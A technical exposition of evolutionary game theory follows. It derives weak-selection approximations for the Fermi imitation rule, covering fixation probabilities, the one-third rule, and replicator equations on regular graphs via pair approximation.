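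Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, describe these games as a voter model slightly disturbed by payoffs. When they expand the rate at which the share of cooperators changes, the term without β is zero. The corresponding rate for pairs of neighbours has a nonzero term without β, so clusters form much faster than the share of cooperators changes. The network derivation depends on this difference in speed.

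On an irregular network, the one-half terms no longer cancel exactly. A player with one neighbour always compares itself with that neighbour, but a neighbour with ten links compares itself with that player only one time in ten. The hub's strategy therefore spreads along the link more often than the other player's does, even when β is zero. Modellers restore the balance by giving each player a weight equal to its number of neighbours.

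The linear term is small in each comparison, but it pushes in a consistent direction, so its effect accumulates faster than chance fluctuations. If every comparison has the same Δ, then after n switches payoffs have moved the number of A-players by about nβΔ/2, and chance has typically moved it by about √n. The two are equal when n = 4/(βΔ)², which is 100 switches if βΔ = 0.2 and 10,000 if βΔ = 0.02. A large population goes through far more switches than a small one before a strategy takes over, so the same small βΔ can be negligible in a small population and decisive in a large one. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* therefore treats Nw much smaller than 1 and Nw much larger than 1 as separate cases, where w is the selection intensity. The one-half approximation needs only βΔ to be small, so results that also need Nβ to be small make a second, stronger assumption.

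### Copying functions other than the logistic

Little of this depends on the logistic curve. Let g(βΔ) be any copying probability that never falls as Δ rises. If g is smooth at zero, then for small βΔ

g(βΔ) ≈ g(0) + g′(0)βΔ.

On a link of a regular graph, the chances of gaining and losing an A-player add up to about 2g(0) and differ by about 2g′(0)βΔ. So g(0) determines how often strategies change, and g′(0) determines how strongly payoffs bias those changes. The Fermi rule has g(0) = 1/2 and g′(0) = 1/4. If g has a quadratic term, it cancels from the difference, as the constant term does, and affects only how often strategies change.

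Adding inertia to the Fermi rule can change g(0) and g′(0) by different proportions. With the inertia constant α = 1, g(0) is 0.269 and g′(0) is 0.197. Players copy an equally successful neighbour about half as often as under the ordinary rule, but the effect of payoff differences is only a fifth weaker. Each switch is therefore more likely to go to the strategy with the higher payoff. Wu and colleagues find that, in a well-mixed population, the ratio g′(0)/g(0) determines how weak selection changes a strategy's chance of taking over.

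They require g(0) to be positive, and proportional imitation shows why. Under that rule a player never copies a neighbour who earns the same or less, so g(0) = 0. Shrinking β makes payoffs matter less and copying rarer, but players still copy only neighbours who earn more. At β = 0 nobody copies anyone, so there is no neutral drift for selection to disturb, and weakening selection only slows the process down.

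Wu and colleagues also require g to be smooth at zero, because a curve with a kink there has different slopes for positive and negative Δ, so no single line fits both sides. This condition matters less than the other one. If g(0) is positive and both slopes are finite, the chances of gaining and losing an A-player on a link still differ by an amount proportional to Δ, with the sum of the two slopes replacing 2g′(0). Strict imitation is a bigger problem because it jumps at zero. It depends only on the sign of βΔ, which is the same for every positive β, so shrinking β has no effect on it.

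A smooth curve also has no linear term if its slope at zero is zero. Wu and colleagues give the example 1/(1 + exp(−(βΔ)³)), which begins 1/2 + (βΔ)³/4. At βΔ = 0.1 it raises the chance of copying by 0.00025, compared with 0.025 under the Fermi rule. Large payoff differences then count disproportionately, so average payoffs are no longer enough to determine the effect of selection.

Two curves that agree near zero can differ further from it. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) compares the Fermi function with a rescaled error function, a similar S-shaped curve. In a three-player game with two strategies, the same strategy was more common at every selection intensity under the Fermi function, but with the error function the more common strategy changed as selection grew stronger.

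### Constants that look alike

Several papers write a copying probability as one half plus a multiple of w times Δ, and the multiples differ. Some of these formulas approximate the Fermi rule, while others are the linear rule, which is a straight line by definition and so has no approximation error. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, proposed the linear rule so that players would need to know only one other player's payoff, not the population's average.

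The table gives the β at which the Fermi rule has the same slope at Δ = 0 as each formula. The last column gives this β for w = 0.1 on the lattice, where the largest payoff difference, Δmax, is 16.

| Where it appears | Copying probability | Matching β | β for w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladon and colleagues; Hauert and McAvoy | 1/2 + (w/4)Δ | w | 0.1 |
| *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) | 1/2 + (w/2)Δ | 2w | 0.2 |
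| Traulsen and colleagues, *Coevolutionary Dynamics* | 1/2 + (w/2)Δ/Δmax | 2w/Δmax | 0.0125 |
| Traulsen and Hauert | 1/2 + wΔ/Δmax | 4w/Δmax | 0.025 |

The same value of w can thus represent selection intensities that differ by a factor of 16. Traulsen and Hauert allow values of w up to 1, but with their constant, the largest payoff differences give probabilities above 1 when w exceeds 1/2.

The sign of the linear term also needs checking. Traulsen and Hauert, and Hauert and McAvoy, print the payoff difference in opposite orders in their Fermi and linear formulas. Taken literally, their linear formulas would make players more likely to copy those who earn less.

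A last discrepancy of a factor of two comes from confusing a copying probability with a growth rate. The equation that Wang and colleagues derive for multiplayer games divides the selection intensity by 2 instead of 4 because it describes how fast a strategy's share changes, and subtracting losses from gains doubles the copying probability's coefficient of one quarter.

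## What does the rule predict in a well-mixed population?

In a well-mixed population, the Fermi rule can be solved without the one-half approximation, which makes it possible to check the approximation's error. All players with the same strategy earn the same payoff, so the number j of A-players among the N players fully describes the state of the population.

That count rises by one when the focal player uses B, the model player uses A and the focal player copies. The probability of this in one step is

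T⁺ = (j/N) · ((N − j)/N) · 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_A − π_B))).

The count falls by one when the strategies are the other way round, with probability

T⁻ = (j/N) · ((N − j)/N) · 1/(1 + exp(β(π_A − π_B))).

In every other case nothing changes.

### From single steps to a differential equation

The two copying probabilities add up to 1, so the chance that the count changes at all is T⁺ + T⁻ = j(N − j)/N², whatever β is. Their difference contains the hyperbolic tangent:

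T⁺ − T⁻ = (j(N − j)/N²) · tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2).

For large N, Traulsen and Hauert treat the share x = j/N as continuous and expand the step-by-step equations in powers of 1/N. The leading term gives the average motion, and the next gives the random spread around it. If one unit of time is N steps, so that each player is focal once per unit on average, the result is the equation that Traulsen and colleagues published in 2006:

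dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2) + √(x(1 − x)/N) · ξ,

where ξ is white noise, meaning random pushes that average zero and are independent from one moment to the next.

The noise term does not contain β or the payoffs. When half the population plays A, chance typically changes that share by 5 percentage points per unit of time if N is 100, and by 0.5 percentage points if N is 10,000. Strictly, this holds only if players update at random moments. If single updates happen at fixed intervals instead, the spread is slightly smaller under strong selection.

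In other copying processes, the noise depends on the payoffs. In the Moran process, for example, a player chosen with probability proportional to fitness produces a copy of itself, which replaces a randomly chosen player. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* derives the noise term for this process, and it contains the two fitnesses. Under the Fermi rule, the noise is the same for any payoffs, so group size can affect only the average motion. Villegas and Meloni (2026) rely on this in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* to compare games played in pairs with games played in threes.

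For small arguments, tanh(z) is close to z, so in a large population with weak selection the equation becomes

dx/dt = (β/2) x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

When β is small, the Fermi rule gives the replicator equation running at β/2 times its usual speed. In the donation game with c = 1, the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 27% in one unit of time under replicator dynamics. At β = 0.1, the same fall takes about 20 units under the Fermi rule.

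With two strategies, stronger selection does not change where an infinite population ends up. The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as π_A − π_B for every β above zero, so the share of A rises, falls or stays constant at the same points whatever the value of β. Only the speed differs, and it levels off as β grows because the copying probability cannot exceed 1.

Traulsen and Hauert simulated a game in which A always earns more than B, starting with 20% A-players and β = 1. With 10,000 players, the 100,000 runs stayed close together as A spread, but with 100 players they soon scattered widely. In a small population, it is therefore more useful to ask how likely each strategy is to take over.

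### The chance of taking over

Let φ_j be the probability that A eventually takes over when there are j A-players. After one step there will be j + 1 of them with probability T⁺, j − 1 with probability T⁻, and otherwise still j. So φ_j must equal the average of φ over these three outcomes, which rearranges to

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = (T⁻/T⁺)(φ_j − φ_{j−1}).

Each extra A-player raises the chance of taking over by some amount, and T⁻/T⁺ is the ratio of each rise to the one before. Under the Fermi rule, this ratio is exp(−βΔ_j), where Δ_j is the payoff lead of A-players over B-players when there are j A-players. There are N rises between φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, so they add up to 1, and the first of them is

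φ_1 = 1/(1 + Σ exp(−β(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k))), summing over k from 1 to N − 1.

The step-by-step formula is exact for any β. The differential equation would give a similar formula with 2 tanh(βΔ/2) in place of βΔ. These two quantities are nearly equal when βΔ is small, but at βΔ = 2 the tanh term is only 1.52, so the step-by-step formula is safer when selection is strong.

In a two-strategy game the lead changes by the same amount with each extra A-player. If players add up their payoffs from all N − 1 partners, then Δ_j = uj + v, with

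u = a_AA − a_AB − a_BA + a_BB and v = N·a_AB − a_AA − (N − 1)·a_BB.

When u = 0 the lead is a constant Δ = v. The sum is then a geometric series, and

φ_j = (1 − exp(−jβΔ))/(1 − exp(−NβΔ)).

The same result holds for a strategy whose fitness is always exp(βΔ) times its rival's, so a game with equal gains from switching behaves like selection in which relative fitness does not depend on how common each strategy is.

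When u is not zero, Traulsen and colleagues replace the sum by an integral. This gives their closed formula, here with u and v twice as large as in their notation:

φ_j = (erf(z_j) − erf(z_0))/(erf(z_N) − erf(z_0)), where z_j = (uj + v)√(β/(2u)).

The error function erf(z) is 2/√π times the area under the curve exp(−y²) between 0 and z. If u is negative, the z_j are imaginary, but the ratio is still real. The error from using an integral shrinks as 1/N². Traulsen and colleagues compared the formulas with 10,000 simulated runs for each starting point and found close agreement even with only 20 players.

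### A prisoner's dilemma with 20 players

Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma with a_AA = 3, a_AB = 1, a_BA = 4 and a_BB = 2, where A is cooperation. This is the donation game with benefit b = 2 and cost c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff. With N = 20 and payoffs summed over all partners, a cooperator always earns 21 less than a defector. The cost of cooperating with 19 partners accounts for 19 of this difference. The other 2 is the benefit from one cooperating partner, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner and so has one fewer than a defector.

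At β = 0.01, βΔ is −0.21. A defector that compares itself with a cooperator copies it with probability 0.4477, and the one-half approximation gives 0.4475. The chance that a lone cooperator takes over is

φ_1 = (exp(0.21) − 1)/(exp(4.2) − 1) ≈ 0.0036,

compared with 0.05 under neutral drift. A lone defector among 19 cooperators takes over with probability 0.19, which makes it 54 times as likely to succeed. Even a population that starts half cooperative ends in full cooperation only 11% of the time.

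Many papers on weak selection expand the fixation probability itself to first order in β. With a constant payoff difference the expansion is

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + βΔ(N − 1)/(2N),

and here it gives −0.05, an impossible probability. The table repeats the comparison for other values of β.

| β | NβΔ | Chance of copying a cooperator: exact | One-half approximation | Lone cooperator takes over: exact | First-order expansion |
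|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.042 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 4.90% | 4.90% |
| 0.001 | −0.42 | 49.48% | 49.48% | 4.07% | 4.00% |
| 0.01 | −4.2 | 44.77% | 44.75% | 0.36% | −4.98% |
| 0.1 | −42 | 10.91% | −2.50% | practically 0 | −94.75% |

The failure at β = 0.01 comes from the second expansion, not the one-half approximation. Using the approximate copying probabilities in the full step-by-step formula gives 0.35%, almost the exact answer. The fixation formula multiplies up to 19 ratios, each equal to exp(0.21), or about 1.23. The product of all 19 is about 54, but the first-order expansion gives 1 + 19 × 0.21, or about 5.

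"Weak selection" therefore has two meanings. The one-half approximation requires only βΔ to be small. The first-order fixation formula requires NβΔ to be small, so that payoffs matter little over a whole takeover. With averaged payoffs, this second condition is that Nβ is much smaller than 1, as Wu and colleagues state it. With added payoffs, as here, N²β must be small.

In a snowdrift game with the same four payoffs rearranged (a_AA = 3, a_AB = 2, a_BA = 4, a_BB = 1), replicator dynamics lead to a stable half-and-half mixture. In a population of 20, one strategy must eventually take over, but the population stays near the mixture for so long that its starting point hardly affects which one does. Traulsen and colleagues found that, from anywhere between 25% and 75% cooperation, cooperators take over about 15% of the time at β = 0.05 and only about 2% at β = 0.1. Defectors win more often because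 players don't play against themselves, so the two strategies earn equal payoffs at 9 cooperators instead of 10. Stronger selection magnifies this asymmetry. It also slows takeover. The waiting time grows exponentially with both N and β, so in a large population the mixture is effectively permanent.

### Large populations and weak selection, in either order

Theorists often assume both a large population and weak selection, and the result can depend on which limit they take first. Suppose A has a constant lead with βΔ = 0.01. In a population of 10, a lone A-player's exact fixation probability is 10.5%, and 1/N + βΔ/2 is a good approximation. In a population of 10,000, the exact probability is 0.995%. The same approximation gives 0.51%, about half the exact value, while βΔ alone gives 1%. Selection on each comparison is equally weak in both populations, but NβΔ is 0.1 in the smaller one and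 100 in the larger.

Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, named the two limits after the order in which they are taken. In the wN limit, the selection intensity w becomes small first, so Nw stays far below 1 as the population grows. In the Nw limit, the population becomes large first, so Nw stays far above 1 as selection weakens.

Jeong and colleagues studied a donation game with a third strategy, the loner, who refuses to play. When a loner meets another player, both receive a fixed payoff g. New strategies appear rarely, by mutation. For a well-mixed population, they used the Moran process with fitness exp(wπ), which has exactly the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule, and calculated how common each strategy is with 10,000 players.

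At Nw = 0.01, cooperators outnumber defectors if c is less than about b/5, regardless of the loners' payoff g. At Nw = 100, defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors, and cooperators displace loners, in a cycle. Cooperators then outnumber defectors if loners displace defectors faster than defectors displace cooperators, which happens when g exceeds c, regardless of b.

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, formally defined the two limits. A statement holds in the wN limit if, for every large enough N, it is true once w is small enough for that N. It holds in the Nw limit if, for every small enough w, it is true once N is large enough for that w. They derived their results for the Moran process. Apart from borderline games, the Fermi rule gives the same leading terms, because the two processes have the same ratio T⁻/T⁺ to first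 order.

The replicator equation and the first-order fixation formula take the limits of large N and weak selection in opposite orders. The differential equation loses its noise only when N grows at fixed β, while the fixation formula requires β to shrink faster than N grows. A modeller who uses both for the same population has to state which regime the population is in. For example, *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* specifies that w·N goes to zero before expanding its fixation probabilities.

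### The one-third rule

The difference matters most in coordination games, where each strategy is the best reply to itself. Replicator dynamics have a tipping point x*, the share of A above which A-players earn more than B-players, so a lone A-player has no chance of taking over an infinite population. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues found that in a large finite population of N players under weak selection, a lone A-player takes over with probability greater than 1/N if x* is below 1/3.

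Expanding the fixation formula to first order in β shows where the third comes from:

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β/N²)[(N − 1)Δ_1 + (N − 2)Δ_2 + … + Δ_{N−1}].

The payoff lead with j A-players has weight N − j, so leads count more when A is rare. The average of j under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Since Δ_j changes in a straight line with j, the weighted average lead is simply the lead at that point. A lone A-player therefore does better than neutral exactly when A-players would out-earn B-players in a population with (N + 1)/3 A-players. In terms of payoffs, this is the condition that Nowak and colleagues derived:

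a_AA(N − 2) + a_AB(2N − 1) > a_BA(N + 1) + a_BB(2N − 4).

For large N, it reduces to a_AA + 2a_AB > a_BA + 2a_BB.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) interpret the weights in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*. They follow a neutral strategy A, introduced by a single player, until it disappears or takes over, and count how often the population changes while there are j A-players. The average count is 2(N − j)/N. Such a strategy usually dies out early, so most of these changes happen while A is rare. Averaged over the changes, a third of a player's opponents use A and the rest use B.

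Nowak and colleagues applied the rule to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move, and a strategy that always defects. The payoffs per round are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In a large population, selection favours tit-for-tat replacing defection if the game lasts more than 3 rounds on average. The average must exceed 6.75 rounds in a population of 4 and 10.5 in a population of 3, because in a very small population helping a partner also means helping a competitor.

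As selection gets stronger, a lone tit-for-tat player's chance of taking over the population first rises and then falls. Under the Fermi rule with 100 players, 10 rounds and averaged payoffs, this chance is 1.2% at β = 0.001, 4.4% at β = 0.1 and 0.4% at β = 1, compared with 1% without selection. Selection favors tit-for-tat only once more than 6% of players use it, and at β = 1 selection almost always eliminates the strategy before it reaches that share.

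*Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* traced this change numerically by fixing w at 0.001 and increasing N. As Nw grows, the largest tipping point at which selection still favours the newcomer falls from 1/3 towards zero. At intermediate Nw, it depends on the whole payoff table. When Nw is large, the classical result holds, and a population using a best reply to itself resists any rare newcomer. According to Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, if w is small, a strategy whose tipping point is above 1/3 is not favoured at any value of Nw.

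That guarantee assumes a constant population size. In simulations of growing populations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants (2016)*, a newcomer's chance of taking over can rise with β even when the tipping point is above 1/3.

Sample and Allen find that a lone A-player is more likely to replace B than a lone B-player is to replace A if a_AA + a_AB > a_BA + a_BB, whether the weak-selection or the large-population limit is taken first. In a coordination game, this condition means that x* is below 1/2.

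| In a coordination game | Selection weak first (Nβ far below 1) | Population large first (Nβ far above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A lone A-player does better than 1/N | if x* < 1/3 | never |
| A replaces B more readily than B replaces A | if x* < 1/2 | if x* < 1/2 |

Under the Fermi rule, the second comparison does not need weak selection. The chance that a lone B-player takes over, divided by the same chance for a lone A-player, is the product of all N − 1 ratios, exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_{N−1})). Because Δ_j is linear in j and the average of j from 1 to N − 1 is N/2, the sum is N − 1 times A's payoff lead in an evenly split population. The strategy that earns more in an evenly split population is therefore more likely to take over, at every β above zero.

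### How much depends on the Fermi rule

Many of these results carry over to other copying functions. If players copy with probability g(βΔ), the ratio T⁻/T⁺ is g(−βΔ)/g(βΔ). Reversing the sign of Δ turns this ratio upside down and so changes the sign of its logarithm. The expansion of the logarithm can therefore contain only odd powers, and

T⁻/T⁺ = exp(−rβΔ + terms of order (βΔ)³), where r = 2g′(0)/g(0).

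The Fermi rule has r = 1. Any other smooth rule with g(0) and g′(0) above zero gives the same fixation probabilities, up to second order, as a Fermi rule with selection intensity rβ. Wu and colleagues established this universality result by calculating the first- and second-order terms directly, and found that the rules start to differ at third order. The one-third rule therefore holds for all these rules.

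So the one half in the one-half approximation is a convention, at least for fixation probabilities. For example, the Fermi rule with inertia constant α = 1 has r = 1.46, so at β = 0.01 it gives nearly the same fixation probabilities as the ordinary Fermi rule at β = 0.0146. The value of r never exceeds 2, however large the inertia.

The Moran process shares the first-order formula, but it shares the second-order formula only if fitness is exponential. Otherwise, its second-order term depends on the payoffs themselves and on the curvature of the function that turns payoff into fitness. The universality result also covers only two strategies. Wu and colleagues cite work showing that, with three strategies, the Fermi rule differs markedly from both the Moran process and the linear rule, even under weak selection.

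The length of a takeover depends on g(0) itself. Without selection, a successful takeover by a single newcomer lasts N(N − 1)/g(0) steps on average. For 20 players, that is 760 steps under the Fermi rule, but about 1,410 with an inertia constant of 1. Selection adds a correction proportional to u, and u is zero in the prisoner's dilemma above.

In any two-strategy game and at any β, a lone A-player that takes over the population needs the same average time as a lone B-player that does. In the prisoner's dilemma at β = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over 54 times less often than a lone defector, but when it does, it takes the same time on average.

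Universality fails when the copying function is flat at zero, as in the cubic example of Wu and colleagues, 1/(1 + exp(−(βΔ)³)). The fixation probability then has no term in β or β², and the first effect of selection is of order β³:

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β³/N²)[(N − 1)Δ_1³ + (N − 2)Δ_2³ + … + Δ_{N−1}³].

The cubic rule uses the same weights, but the average of the cubed leads is not the cube of the average lead, so the sign of the sum no longer depends on the lead at one third. In a large population playing a coordination game, the sum changes sign when the tipping point is about 0.377. A newcomer whose tipping point is 0.35 is therefore slightly less likely to take over than a neutral one under the Fermi rule, and slightly more likely under the cubic rule.

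## How does the approximation give a replicator equation on a regular network?

In a well-mixed population, the share x of A-players determines everyone's expected payoff, so a single equation for x describes the dynamics. On a network, payoffs also depend on how the players are arranged. For the same x, A-players mostly earn a_AA if they are clustered together and a_AB if they are scattered among B-players. An equation for x therefore needs a rule that predicts the strategies of a player's neighbours.

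Ohtsuki and Nowak derived a replicator equation for regular graphs in which every player has more than two neighbours. They used pair approximation, a method from population biology that describes a network by how often each kind of neighbouring pair occurs and ignores longer-range correlations. In an appendix, they apply it to the Fermi rule, with payoffs added up over the k neighbours. For two strategies, the calculation needs only counting and a little algebra.

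Let q(A|B) be the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour of a B-player uses A, and define q(A|A), q(B|A) and q(B|B) in the same way, so that q(A|A) + q(B|A) = 1. The network is infinitely large, and each player is focal once per unit of time on average.

### Strategies spread only across A–B links

Copying changes nothing when the focal player and the model player share a strategy. Let P be the chance that a randomly drawn player uses B and a randomly drawn neighbour of that player uses A, so P = (1 − x) q(A|B). The chance of drawing an A-player and then a B-neighbour, x q(B|A), also equals P, because both draws select a link between an A-player and a B-player, and on a regular graph every link is equally likely to be drawn from either end.

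Take one such link and write Δ for the A-player's payoff minus the B-player's. If the B-player is focal, it copies with probability p(Δ) and A gains a player. If the A-player is focal, it copies with probability p(−Δ) and A loses one. The share of A-players therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = P × the mean of [p(Δ) − p(−Δ)] = P × the mean of tanh(βΔ/2),

where the mean runs over all A–B links. This holds for any β. When βΔ is small on every link, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, and

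dx/dt ≈ (β/2) × P × the mean of Δ.

The halves cancel, and the mean of Δ depends only on how many neighbours of each kind the two players have on average. The remaining unknowns are P and this mean.

### Random copying sets the pair frequencies

When β is close to zero, x barely changes, but players still copy each other about half the time, so the arrangement of strategies keeps changing. We can find where the arrangement settles by tracking the number of A–A links.

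When a B-player copies an A-neighbour, each of its links to an A-player becomes an A–A link. One of these leads to the model player. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours uses A with probability q(A|B), so the network gains 1 + (k − 1) q(A|B) such links on average. When an A-player copies a B-neighbour, the network loses an A–A link for every A-neighbour the focal player had. The model player uses B, so the average loss is (k − 1) q(A|A). Without selection, both kinds of event are equally common, and the number of A–A links stops changing when

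1 + (k − 1) q(A|B) = (k − 1) q(A|A), or q(A|A) − q(A|B) = 1/(k − 1).

The two expressions for P must also agree, so (1 − x) q(A|B) = x(1 − q(A|A)). Substituting q(A|A) = q(A|B) + 1/(k − 1) gives q(A|B) = x − x/(k − 1), and therefore

- q(A|B) = x(k − 2)/(k − 1),
- q(A|A) = x(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1),
- P = x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1).

When each player has four neighbours and half the population plays A, two-thirds of an A-player's neighbours play A, but only one-third of a B-player's do. P is 1/6, compared with 1/4 in a random arrangement. This clustering comes entirely from players copying their neighbours and does not depend on payoffs.

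The formulas also show why k must exceed 2. On a ring, k = 2 and 1/(k − 1) = 1, so the condition is met only when all neighbours of A-players use A. Clusters on an infinite ring keep growing, P falls towards zero, and there are no settled pair frequencies to use in the next step.

The same counting gives the speed at which pairs settle. Let h stand for q(A|A) − q(A|B). Each kind of event happens at the rate P/2 per player, and there are kx q(A|A)/2 A–A links per player, so

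(kx/2) × dq(A|A)/dt = (P/2)[1 − (k − 1)h].

Since x is nearly constant, q(A|A) = x + (1 − x)h and P = x(1 − x)(1 − h), which turns this into

dh/dt = (1 − h)(1 − (k − 1)h)/k.

If strategies start out arranged at random, h rises from zero and settles at 1/(k − 1). With four neighbours, it reaches 90% of that value in about 3.9 units of time.

### The payoffs at the two ends of a link

An A-player linked to a B-player earns a_AB from that link. Its other k − 1 neighbours use A with probability q(A|A) and B with probability q(B|A). The formulas above give (k − 1) q(A|A) = (k − 2)x + 1 and (k − 1) q(B|A) = (k − 2)(1 − x), so the A-player's expected payoff is

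a_AB + [(k − 2)x + 1] a_AA + (k − 2)(1 − x) a_AB = a_AA + a_AB + (k − 2) f_A,

where f_A = x a_AA + (1 − x) a_AB is what an A-player earns per game in a well-mixed population. By the same steps, the B-player's expected payoff is a_BA + a_BB + (k − 2) f_B.

Each of the two players therefore has, on average, k − 2 neighbours who resemble a random sample of the population. The remaining two are one player with its own strategy, which is the result of clustering, and the rival at the other end of the link. The mean of Δ is

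(k − 2)(f_A − f_B) + a_AA + a_AB − a_BA − a_BB.

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, four neighbours per player and half the population cooperating, a linked cooperator and defector each have two cooperating neighbours on average. The cooperator's mean payoff is 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2 and the defector's is 2 × 3 = 6, so the mean of Δ is −4.

### The replicator equation on a graph

Multiplying β/2 by P and the mean of Δ gives

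dx/dt = [β(k − 2)²/(2(k − 1))] × x(1 − x) × [f_A − f_B + (a_AA + a_AB − a_BA − a_BB)/(k − 2)].

Without the last fraction, this would be the replicator equation at a different speed. Ohtsuki and Nowak interpret the fraction as the effect of local competition. The difference a_AA − a_BB compares how well each strategy does against itself, which matters because players with the same strategy cluster, and a_AB − a_BA compares what the two strategies earn against each other. Under pairwise comparison, both differences have the same weight.

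The equation is still a replicator equation, but for a different payoff table. If m is the last fraction, the new table replaces a_AB with a_AB + m and a_BA with a_BA − m. For the donation game above, m = (2 − 1 − 3 − 0)/2 = −1. A cooperator effectively earns −2 against a defector instead of −1, and a defector earns 4 against a cooperator instead of 3, so pairwise comparison under weak selection does not help cooperation in this game.

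The local term is easier to interpret once it is split into a_AA − a_BA, A's advantage against an A-player, and a_AB − a_BB, its advantage against a B-player. Together they are twice A's payoff lead in an evenly split population. Because the lead changes in a straight line with x, the whole bracket is k/(k − 2) times the ordinary well-mixed lead, evaluated at the share

x′ = [(k − 2)x + 1]/k

instead of at x. This x′ is the average fraction of A-players among the neighbours of either player on an A–B link. It is the same for both because random copying keeps the number of A–A links steady only if the B-players who copy A have as many A-neighbours, on average, as the A-players who copy B.

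With four neighbours, x′ stays between 1/4 and 3/4 even when x is close to 0 or 1, because the two players on an A–B link always have each other as neighbours and usually have some of their own kind as well. If a well-mixed population would settle at a share x* of A-players, the network moves that point to (kx* − 1)/(k − 2), which is further from one-half unless x* is exactly one-half. With k = 4, a mixture of 40% A-players becomes 30%, and a mixture of 20% disappears because the formula gives a negative share.

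### More strategies, more neighbours and birth-death updating

With n strategies, each pair of strategies i and j contributes a term of the same form. The chance of drawing an i-player with a j-neighbour is x_i x_j (k − 2)/(k − 1), and the i-player on such a link earns a_ii + a_ij + (k − 2) f_i. Adding up over all j gives

dx_i/dt = [β(k − 2)²/(2(k − 1))] × x_i × [Σ_j x_j (a_ij + b_ij) − φ], with b_ij = (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(k − 2),

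where φ is the average payoff per game in a well-mixed population. Since b_ij = −b_ji, whatever i gains from local competition with j is lost by j, and the average φ does not change. Moving a game from a well-mixed population to a regular graph therefore amounts to adding the table b to the table a.

As k grows, b_ij shrinks in proportion to 1/(k − 2), so the local term disappears. The factor in front grows, because players who add up their payoffs over more neighbours have larger payoff differences. Averaging payoffs instead divides this factor by k, and it then approaches β/2, the factor in the well-mixed equation. The table shows how quickly the network's effect decreases with k.

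| Neighbours per player, k | q(A&#124;A) − q(A&#124;B) | A–B links compared with a random arrangement | Weight of the local term, 1/(k − 2) | Factor in front compared with β/2, averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 50% | 1 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.25 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 89% | 0.13 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 | 97% |

Ohtsuki and Nowak obtained the same equation, apart from its speed, for birth-death updating. Under that rule, a player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + wπ, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. On an A–B link, each player replaces the other at a rate proportional to its own fitness. The difference is wΔ, compared with βΔ/2 for pairwise comparison. Without selection, a random player's strategy passes to a random neighbour under both rules, so they produce the same pair frequencies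 on a regular graph.

With w = β, birth-death updating runs exactly twice as fast as pairwise comparison, because every birth replaces a neighbour but only half of all comparisons lead to copying. Pairs also settle twice as fast, so both rules follow the same path. Death-birth updating gives a different table b, in which payoffs against one's own strategy count k + 1 times as much as payoffs against the rival strategy.

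### What each assumption does

The infinite population removes chance, as it does in the well-mixed case, so the expected change in x becomes the derivative dx/dt.

When x changes much more slowly than the pair frequencies, the calculation can use settled pair frequencies at every moment. Selection shifts these frequencies by an amount of order β, and since dx/dt already has a factor of β, the resulting error in dx/dt is of order β². For the donation game with k = 4, c = 1 and β = 1/300, x falls from 50% by less than half a percentage point in the 3.9 units of time that pairs need to settle. With β = 0.1, the same equation gives a fall of about 13 points in that time, so x changes substantially before the pairs can settle.

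Pair closure assumes that the strategies of a player's neighbours are independent of each other once the player's own strategy is known. The derivation used this assumption whenever it took q(A|A) as the probability that another neighbour of a linked A-player plays A, ignoring that the player has a B-neighbour. Without closure, the equation for pairs would contain the frequencies of triples, the equation for triples would contain those of larger groups, and so on without end.

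The tree-like network makes closure plausible. An infinite tree has no loops, so two neighbours of the same player are connected only through that player. Large random regular graphs come close to this because short loops become rare as the number of players grows.

Tracing strategies back in time under neutral copying shows which parts of the result depend on closure. Each player took their strategy from a neighbour, who had taken it from one of their own neighbours, and so on, so each strategy's history is a random walk over the network. Two players have the same strategy if their histories meet and independent strategies otherwise. *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients* (Durrett, 2014) used these walks to study birth-death and death-birth updating on infinite lattices.

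On an infinite tree, each step takes two separate walks closer together with probability 1/k and further apart with probability (k − 1)/k, so walks that start from neighbouring players meet with probability 1/(k − 1). This equals the value of q(A|A) − q(A|B) found above, so P is exact there and does not depend on pair closure.

The mean of Δ is different because it involves three players in a row. As Durrett points out, pair closure amounts to assuming that the meeting of the first two players' histories is independent of the meeting of the last two. This is not quite true even on a tree, because the histories of the two outer players can meet at the middle player's position after the middle player's own history has moved elsewhere. The true weight of the local term is therefore somewhat larger than 1/(k − 2).

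Loops make the difference much larger. On a cubic lattice, where each player has six neighbours, the histories of two neighbours meet with probability 36%, compared with 20% on a tree of the same degree. Durrett's theorem for birth-death updating gives an equation with the same two terms as Ohtsuki and Nowak's, but its constants come from the random walks that trace these histories. Durrett reports simulations of three walks that imply a weight of about 0.5 for the local term, twice the 0.25 that pair approximation gives for k = 6. Since pairwise comparison and birth-death updating agree to first order in β, the same correction applies to the Fermi rule.

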